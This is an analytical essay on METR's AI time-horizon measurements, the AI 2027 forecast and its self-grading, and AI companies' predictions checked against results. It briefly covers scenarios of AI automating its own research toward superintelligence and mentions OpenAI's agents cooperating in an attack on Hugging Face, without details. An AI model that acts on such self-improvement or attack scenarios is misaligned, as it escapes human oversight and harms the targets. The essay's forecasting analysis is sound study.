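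The reported level also roughly agrees with the older series. Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February, and doubling that every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI launched Astra. This is weak confirmation because Opus 4.6's interval was very wide and METR changed the tasks in between.

### Estimated human times

The new tasks address the complaint that METR had too few long ones, but they make its reliance on estimated human times a more serious problem. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. If those estimates are twice as long as the true times, Astra's time horizon is two and a half working days rather than a full week.

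*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's earlier series. METR had treated each task's human time as exactly known, even when it was based on a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who fail a task would presumably have needed longer than those who succeed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI wrote nearly all of the analysis code, but ErnestScribbler published it, so others can check it.

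The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all these variations. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the ratios between them stay the same. For example, increases from 10 hours to 20 and from 23 hours to 46 are each one doubling.

The doubling time changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR used stronger experts for harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but lacks the data to test this. Suppose METR finds that the best horizon grew from 1 hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. If the tasks METR rates at 16 hours would take an ordinary professional 32, the true growth is five doublings, and the doubling time is a fifth shorter than METR calculated. Overestimating the longest tasks has the opposite effect. If tasks that METR rates at 40 hours really take 20, the growth from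 Opus 4.6 to Astra shrinks from 1.7 doublings to 0.7, and the doubling time over those seven months rises from about 4 months to 9.5. The new doubling time depends heavily on whether METR estimates week-long tasks as well as it measured short ones. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge that most of the task times are estimates, and they explain in an appendix how they estimated difficulty.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were an exceedingly small and biased sample drawn from its own peers. This is a good reason to distrust the exact number of hours, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend, because people who are equally fast or slow at everything would shift all the horizons together.

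Marcus objects to the more basic premise that the time a task takes people measures its difficulty for an AI, which he calls flawed. Ord thinks the clear trend suggests that METR is measuring something real, but he also gives reasons for caution. AI fails at some simple puzzles about space or everyday physics that people solve in moments, and it quickly finishes some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

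*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examines this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It treats METR's method as a form of item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. METR in effect uses the time a task takes humans as the measure of its difficulty. This works well over the whole range of lengths, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Marcus's objection is therefore too strong for METR's collection as a whole but has some force within that range. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside it, so that figure may be less trustworthy than its 50% horizon of more than two hours. The analysis cannot show how well human time would work for tasks unlike those METR chose.

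### Work that is hard to check

Most of METR's tasks have a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. Witkin considers them so unrealistic that the results are almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace office workers, and he cites METR's own list of differences from real work. The tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against. Few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. Lee adds that workers often have to find out what needs doing, that goals can change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good.

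Automatic scoring might also make progress look faster than it is on other kinds of task. Ord notes that it suits reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many solutions and developers reward the successful ones. Developers can run this training cheaply when a program checks the solutions, so models may improve fastest on the kind of task METR measures. Second Thoughts argued from the start that people who read the 2025 paper as a prediction of AGI within five years had misunderstood it. OpenAI has since reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing.

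METR never claimed that its tasks were typical of all work, and in November it added some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's research. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A year earlier, METR had rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", but it rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than the standard for actual use. It would also help to know how many designs by human researchers METR's staff would have accepted, because most first proposals for an evaluation are probably not worth running. The philosophy task does have a human comparison, but skill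 at scoring arguments may have little to do with choosing a good research project.

METR cannot readily calculate a time horizon for such work. The method needs many tasks of known length that a model either passes or fails, but METR has only a few judgement tasks, and their results depend on the scorers' opinions. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", Faisal reports. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Putz expects that trends in such work will remain difficult to establish, so a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's other tasks gives little indication of how soon AI will be able to choose its own research projects.

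## How forecasts of long autonomous work compare with results

METR measures what AI can do at the time of testing. Forecasters have to extend the trend in those measurements to predict when AI will work alone for months. Some published numerical forecasts early enough to compare with results now.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed of these forecasts. Published on 3 April 2025, it tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues included many numbers, partly so that people could later see who had been right.

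### The predictions in AI 2027

The table combines figures from the story with figures from the models behind it.

| By | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems to fix in open-source software, is 85%; the leading company is worth $500 billion |
| End of 2025 | The leading company has $18 billion in annualised revenue |
| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast |
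| End of 2026 | The leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and is worth $2.5 trillion; the 80% time horizon in coding is about three working weeks; algorithmic progress is 1.9 times as fast |
| Early 2027 | Algorithmic progress is three times as fast, and AI takes over all coding |
| Late 2027 | An "intelligence explosion" leads to superintelligence |

In *AI 2027*, "1.5 times as fast" means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and most of the rest comes from computing power. If computing power grows as before, total progress is therefore only 1.25 times as fast.

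The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year (the mode), and their medians were later. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later or never, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Alexander, whose median was later still, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so he presumably saw about one chance in five that events would go at least that fast. Events could therefore happen well after the story's dates without showing that the authors' forecasts were wrong.

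AI 2027 also presents its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 as much more reliable than the rest. Those forecasts mostly extend straight trend lines, but the forecast for 2027 depends on a guess about how much AI would speed up AI research. The paper estimates that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster, so a year in the scenario could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

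### How the authors grade themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months. The pace is 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.42, close to the project's own grade of 0.44.

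If we divide the story's timetable by the pace, AI would take over coding about 21 months after publication and reach superintelligence after about 33 months.

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.6 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

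The project estimated an overall pace of about 0.65 for 2025. It thought the dates in that row were slightly too early because it expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future. With that correction, its forecast for the transition ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

| Measure in 2025 | Forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
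| 80% time horizon in coding | Two different curves | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| AI's effect on research speed | A rising multiplier | Estimates only | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Continued fast growth | Mostly as forecast | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

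The clearest miss was on SWE-bench, where the best score rose by 2.5 points instead of the forecast 13. The grade for research speed looks worse, but it is weaker evidence of a miss, because the forecasters had decided since publication that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they first thought. Suppose they had forecast that the research speed multiplier would rise from 1.10 to 1.20, and now believe it rose from 1.02 to 1.12. It grew by as much as they forecast, but measured from the original starting point of 1.10, it gained only 0.02 of the expected 0.10, which is graded as a pace of 0.2.

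The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are weighted. The project averaged across categories and got 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power. Averaging by category is sensible, since the project's main purpose is to measure how capable AI has become, and computing power is an input to that.

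By August 2026 the project's grade had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a central figure. The grade rose partly because they stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They still counted a measure of public interest in AI, which they called their biggest error. Public interest hardly affects how fast AI improves, so they could fairly have dropped that measure too, which would have raised the grade further.

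The authors grade the story's events by judgement. They were roughly right that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and that few people would use them for errands such as ordering food. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but at the start of 2026 they put the lead at no more than two months. "China Wakes Up", the story's chapter for mid-2026, was mostly wrong, because they saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies into one national project. The chapter's estimate that China's models were about six months behind was more accurate, since the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months. Grading this way leaves the authors a lot of discretion. One reader complained that they had counted a prediction of "frequently" updated models as correct without defining the word.

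### The wrongly drawn curve

The forecast of time horizons has two grades because the project had published the wrong curve. In April 2025 it shared a graph forecasting the 80% horizon, but the graph contained an error and rose faster than the project's model implied. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted and 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve, which the project took from the middle of the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The lower grade is the fair one for the forecast the public saw, but the higher grade is better evidence about the model.

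The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The blogger titotal objected that the forecast's model predicted such a coder years later than the project's story, AI 2027, did. In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the project agreed that the median was 2029 or 2030, depending on the version, but pointed out that the model still gave a 25% to 40% chance by the end of 2027. That is a reasonable defence of a story about the most likely year. The project also acknowledged that some of the criticism had helped it build the model's next version.

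A more important disagreement is whether the doubling time stays fixed or shrinks. With a fixed doubling time of four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. One reader objected that a fixed doubling time would make the whole story years slower. The authors replied that they had given both possibilities some probability, and had formed their views before METR published its graph.

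The end of 2026 is a much harder test of the upward bend than 2025 was. The corrected curve matched results at the start of the year, before most of the bend, but by the end of the year it reaches an 80% horizon of three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was 63 minutes, so AI would need almost seven doublings in ten months, or one every month and a half. METR's November results show slower growth, suggesting an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 13 hours for Astra. Even the top of that range is only about a ninth of what the curve predicts, and one more doubling by the end of the year would still leave a large gap. Naam, who uses OpenAI's internal data, also finds that horizons on real work have grown much more slowly than the scenario predicts.

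### How the authors' own dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecast dates later and then earlier. They have also changed the event they forecast, so the table lists the event with each date.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | – | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion; Lifland: superhuman coder |
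| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | AGI |
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2030s | Automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Automated coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

A new model was one reason for the later dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The dates began to move earlier again in spring 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

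In August, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, where a speed-up of 2 means they work twice as fast. They assumed that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028 for the automated coder. But he also thought the current speed-up could be as low as about 1.04. The extra speed would then have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the forecast to spring 2030.

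Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from this method, from the time horizons and from a third method based on AI companies' revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The ranges were also very wide, with Lifland giving a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

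Less than three months later, all of them moved again. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The more exact estimate of 1.9 that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the same result, because 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 is 1.72. Even Kokotajlo's settings of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

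The authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. With such AI, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his forecast has moved roughly a year earlier, while Lifland's has moved about three years earlier.

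| Method in November 2026 | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
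| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The extrapolations in the first four rows could be too late because they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research. They could also be too early, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The date in the last row depends most on METR's estimate. The authors ran their model many times, discarded the runs that didn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and checked when the rest produced a superhuman researcher. But few runs reached 1.7, and METR's range is wide. If Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up due to AI was 1.24 rather than 1.7, and the update loses most of its basis. When the authors also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became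 later, because that implies slower growth.

Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, and that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that anyone who believed what the companies were already saying should have updated months earlier.

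Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the size of that lead depends on how the two measures are compared. If algorithms supply half of all progress, algorithmic progress has to be 2.4 times as fast for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast. The story reaches 2.4 around January 2027, so by this rough conversion the lead is only about two months. Either way, actual progress is ahead of the story on research speed and far behind it on time horizons. An overall pace such as 75% doesn't show this difference, and research speed and time horizons suggest very different dates.

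### Other forecasters

Other forecasters made mistakes similar to those in *AI 2027*. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Their forecast of the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, found that her own forecasts for 2025 had also been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

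In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, but METR has already reported one of a working week. She predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $110 billion in December, more than three times the figure a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $110 billion by autumn. She was closer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where she predicted a top score of 169. The AI Futures Project's August figures, 161 points and growth of 15 points a year, imply about 167 by the end of December. She expected a score of 169 to correspond to about 80% on the easier FrontierMath problems, but Astra's score of 98% suggests that this was too cautious.

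Other well-informed people were also too cautious in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to thezvi. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes repeated surprise, first at Claude Opus 4.5 and a rival OpenAI coding model, then at Opus 4.6. The post's conclusion covers only software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, especially those that need few new ideas.

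Sceptics have fared worst on revenue. *AI 2027* forecast that OpenAI would take in $140 billion in 2027. The critical essay *Comments on “AI 2027”* called this implausible, partly because OpenAI itself didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. In its own *AI 2027*, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the research but was less confident of early dates, treated $100 billion by mid-2027 as necessary to pay for the scenario's computing power. Anthropic has since come within reach of these numbers. To earn $140 billion in 2027, it would need to grow by about 22% a quarter from the third quarter of 2026, about half as fast as it grew in that quarter. The forecast was about OpenAI and may still fail, but it no longer looks implausible.

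| Measure | Forecast | Result so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| SWE-bench, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $55 billion | $67 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter | Too low |
| Three companies' annualised revenue, December 2026 (Cotra) | $110 billion | $117 billion to $137 billion for two of them | Too low |
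| Leading company's value, end of 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $2.5 trillion | About $1.5 trillion for Anthropic in November | Too high so far |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | About 40 hours | Too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About 120 hours | Perhaps 4 to 13 hours | Much too high |
| AI's effect on research speed in 2026 (Greenblatt) | 1.15 to 1.3 | About 1.7 at Anthropic, with wide uncertainty | Probably too low |

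The revenue forecasts all erred in the same direction. One explanation is that revenue can grow tenfold without any large advance in ability, as more customers discover what existing models can do. A percentage score, by contrast, has a ceiling, and the last problems are often the hardest. But this doesn't explain the errors in the time-horizon forecasts, because time horizons have no ceiling and those errors went in both directions. The time-horizon forecasts differed from each other more than the results did. Cotra expected growth close to the recent trend, and actual growth was slightly faster. The *AI 2027* curve included an acceleration that has not appeared in METR's figures.

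The table is also a small and uneven sample. SWE-bench appears twice, and two of the three companies account for most of their combined revenue. This is not enough to show that forecasters always overestimate benchmark scores, especially since Cotra's forecast for FrontierMath was too low.

### Why a correct benchmark forecast does not confirm a forecast of AGI

A result supports one theory over another only if the two theories gave it different probabilities. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2027 and another thinks today's methods will never lead to it. The optimist gives an 80% chance that the best time horizon will pass 24 hours this year, and the sceptic gives 70%. If it does, someone who found both equally credible should now favour the optimist, but only by 8 to 7, or 53% to 47%. In much of the debate about AGI, the two sides expect similar benchmark results. One sceptic who expects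 no superhuman AI engineers before 2030 told Kokotajlo that he could easily see METR's trend continuing until models beat its eight-hour tasks, but that he didn't expect the ability to carry over to real work.

If the sceptic had given only a 10% chance, the same result would be stronger evidence, favouring the optimist by 8 to 1. Forecasters who want to settle the argument should therefore look for measures for which their predictions differ. Research speed is one, because a rapid take-off requires AI to speed up research greatly, and people who expect normal progress do not predict that. Time horizons would help less, unless they started to double much faster.

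Early results are especially weak evidence for the later predictions in *AI 2027*, because it based 2025 and 2026 on trends that many of its critics also accepted. A close match for those years shows that the forecast extrapolated the trends well, but not that a company that automates coding will have superintelligence within a year. That would also require AI to become good at deciding what to study, chip shortages not to slow experiments too much, and each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Benchmark scores from 2025 don't measure any of these conditions directly.

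### The wait for month-long tasks

The date when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month is easier to calculate, though it still depends on some uncertain assumptions. If a working month is 160 hours and Astra's 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, two more doublings are enough:

Months to wait = doubling time in months × log₂(160 ÷ current horizon in hours)

The table applies this formula to three of METR's doubling times and to the 5.5-month doubling time that the AI Futures Project assumed before April 2026. The last two columns are for 80% reliability, with a current 80% horizon of either 13 or 4 hours.

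| Doubling time | 50% reliability | 80% reliability, from 13 hours | 80% reliability, from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5.5 months | August 2027 | April 2028 | February 2029 |
| 7 months | November 2027 | October 2028 | October 2029 |

The required reliability matters at least as much as the doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven delays the date for 50% reliability by seven months. Requiring 80% reliability, with the lower starting point, delays it by a year. A company that can cheaply check the result and try again might use an AI that fails half the time, but one that has to pay an expert to inspect a month of work each time would probably wait for a more reliable AI.

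The starting point is also uncertain. If METR's week-long tasks would take people only half a week, every date in the table would be one doubling time later. The AI Futures Project's steeper curves would make the dates only slightly earlier over so few doublings. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the two doublings needed to reach month-long tasks take 6.8 months instead of 7.2.

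## Developers' own predictions checked against events

AI companies and their leaders have also predicted when such AI will arrive, usually in looser language than forecasters use. Some of these predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, while others would be hard to call wrong whatever happened. In two cases, the company made its definition easier to meet after naming a date.

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Later change to the definition |
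|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Failed on the most natural reading | None, but "the code" could mean several things |
| Altman: agents "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Too vague to fail | None |
| OpenAI: an AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition | Relaxed by the time OpenAI announced success |
| Altman: AGI inside OpenAI | End of 2026 | Open, and outsiders may be unable to check it | None |
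| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open, but unlikely | Relaxed in March 2025, five months after Amodei first named a date |
| Hassabis: AGI | 2028 or 2029, previously 2030 to 2035 | Open | None |

### Powerful AI, property by property

Anthropic put its March 2025 prediction most firmly on its website: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from autumn 2025. He took "we expect" to mean a probability of about 50%, and "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, or the first six if one is generous. He would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the following:

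- Advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
- Do virtually all the remote work of a company or laboratory in most scientific fields.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The prediction therefore has some months left. The table compares events so far with the four properties that Anthropic listed alongside the date, and then with the two from Amodei's 2024 essay that Anthropic had dropped.

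| Property | Position in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Partly met | Outstanding results in mathematics, less clear elsewhere |
| Uses every interface that a person doing digital work can use | Partly met | Astra scores 72.6% on a test of computer use |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | AI can finish week-long tasks, but probably only about half the time |
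| Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools | Impossible to judge | The best-known tests involve only software |
| 2024 only: millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Impossible to judge | It depends on chips and running costs that outsiders can't see |
| 2024 only: copies work together | Met | OpenAI's agents have done so, including in the attack on Hugging Face |

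AI comes closest to the Nobel standard in mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196* (thezvi newsletter, November 2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Computer checking makes an error in the argument unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof holds up, few human mathematicians have done anything comparable. But Alpoge's involvement makes it hard to tell what Claude could have done alone, and mathematics is only one discipline.

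The evidence is less favourable in AI research, another of the fields in question. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded, among other things, that AI by itself cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI is further behind in writing, and Zvi calls it "remarkably bad" at the job. This weakness counts only against the 2024 definition, since the 2025 list leaves out writing.

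The change in wording matters even more for computer use. Astra can mostly navigate interfaces, as the 2025 list requires, but its scores on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench are far below the 2024 standard of outperforming the most capable humans.

METR's latest result meets Anthropic's requirement for task length but probably not for quality, because Anthropic compared the system to "a highly capable employee". The wording allows the system to seek clarification and feedback, so an agent could still qualify if it stops to ask which of two datasets to use, but not if it needs a person to fix its mistakes.

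The property about the physical world sets no level of skill. A system that sent one correct command to a laboratory robot might count, and by that standard today's models almost certainly pass. If the system has to run a laboratory's experiments for a month, neither METR's tasks nor ARC Prize's games help determine whether today's models pass.

Amodei gave the clearest evidence that powerful AI had not arrived by the end of November. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, he wrote on 30 November that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future". That ability is close to the first of Greenblatt's three tests. His statement probably covers Anthropic's unreleased models too. METR found three that had finished training between July and October,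 and Amodei presumably knew about them when he wrote.

The prediction included no exception for deliberate delays, but it might be fair to allow for the six weeks by which Anthropic has postponed training its next model. On the generous reading, that would extend the deadline from the end of June 2027 to the middle of August, though the postponement would not explain a much later arrival.

### The milestones that the prediction implied

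Anthropic gave a date for powerful AI but, as far as Greenblatt knew, almost no intermediate milestones. He therefore derived some from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches roughly that level in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025, 27 months before that point. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, those 27 months of progress would have to happen in 17, so he shortened every interval in the scenario to about 60% of its length.

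| Date | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | Roughly met for task length |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks | Speed possibly met, task length missed |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; most tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks | Speed possibly met, task length missed by a wide margin |
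| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects from scratch, if the result is easy to check | At least close |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Not met at the start of the month |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | Open |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Open |

Greenblatt's task lengths refer to ordinary engineering work inside an AI company. He thought this work was harder for AI than METR's tasks, so his rule of thumb was to halve METR's 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Half of that is at least 8 hours, a full working day, so the first milestone arrived roughly on time.

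After that, AI fell behind the timetable. Astra's horizon in September was about 40 hours, which the halving rule reduces to 20 hours, or two and a half working days. The June milestone had already called for two weeks. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach two weeks in about April 2027, ten months late. If the "many months" in the September milestone means at least three, AI would reach that milestone in early 2028, well over a year late. These delays depend on the halving rule, which was a guess about models in 2025, and on the estimated human times behind METR's newest results.

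The milestone for huge software projects was the one AI came closest to reaching early. Redwood Research had found earlier in 2026 that AI could "often" complete such projects. Greenblatt's example for late 2026 was rewriting the Rust programming language's compiler in C without making it slower. "Often" is weaker than "usually", but the difference is small compared with the delay on other engineering work.

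Anthropic's staff report a larger speedup than the timetable required. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that those using its most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The September milestone was five times, by which Greenblatt meant that AI should be worth as much to the company as making every research engineer work five times as fast. But informal polls of people using the best model can't establish that AI is worth that much. Someone who has AI write ten extra analyses may count all ten as output, even if only two were worth doing.

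Greenblatt had also warned that making engineers much faster would speed up AI progress far less, because researchers would still need ideas and computing power. He estimated that engineers working ten times as fast might make progress only about 70% faster. This happens to match the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived for AI's effect from METR's estimates, although their range is wide. Full automation would be a much larger change, and METR found that people at Anthropic were still directing the research.

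The public record has sometimes understated progress. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders checking the milestones in August would therefore have thought Anthropic was further behind than it was.

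Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and his own forecast was too cautious. He expected December 2026 to look like the milestone for March: engineers about 1.75 times as fast, and AI completing tasks of nearly a day. In doublings of task length, starting from the 1.5 hours he assumed for October 2025, the comparison is:

| Path | Task length inside AI companies | Doublings since October 2025 |
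|---|---|---|
| Milestones implied by Anthropic's date | 480 hours in September 2026 | 8.3 |
| Greenblatt's forecast | About 8 hours in December 2026 | 2.4 |
| Half of METR's horizon for Astra | 20 hours in September 2026 | 3.7 |

Progress was clearly faster than Greenblatt expected but less than half as fast as Anthropic's predicted date for powerful AI required. He had said in advance that if progress fell between the two forecasts, he should expect powerful AI sooner and Anthropic should probably expect it later. He had also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic passed that by autumn 2026.

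If powerful AI does not arrive by mid-2027, that will count against Anthropic's judgement, but not decisively. Anthropic's forecast gave a 50% chance of it not arriving by then, and Greenblatt's gave 94%, so someone who had found the two equally credible should then favour Greenblatt's by about 65% to 35%. Greenblatt made the same point less formally, noting that events with a 50% chance often don't happen. He gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, and cared more about whether it would admit the mistake.

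### How much code AI writes

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". These deadlines fell in September 2025 and March 2026.

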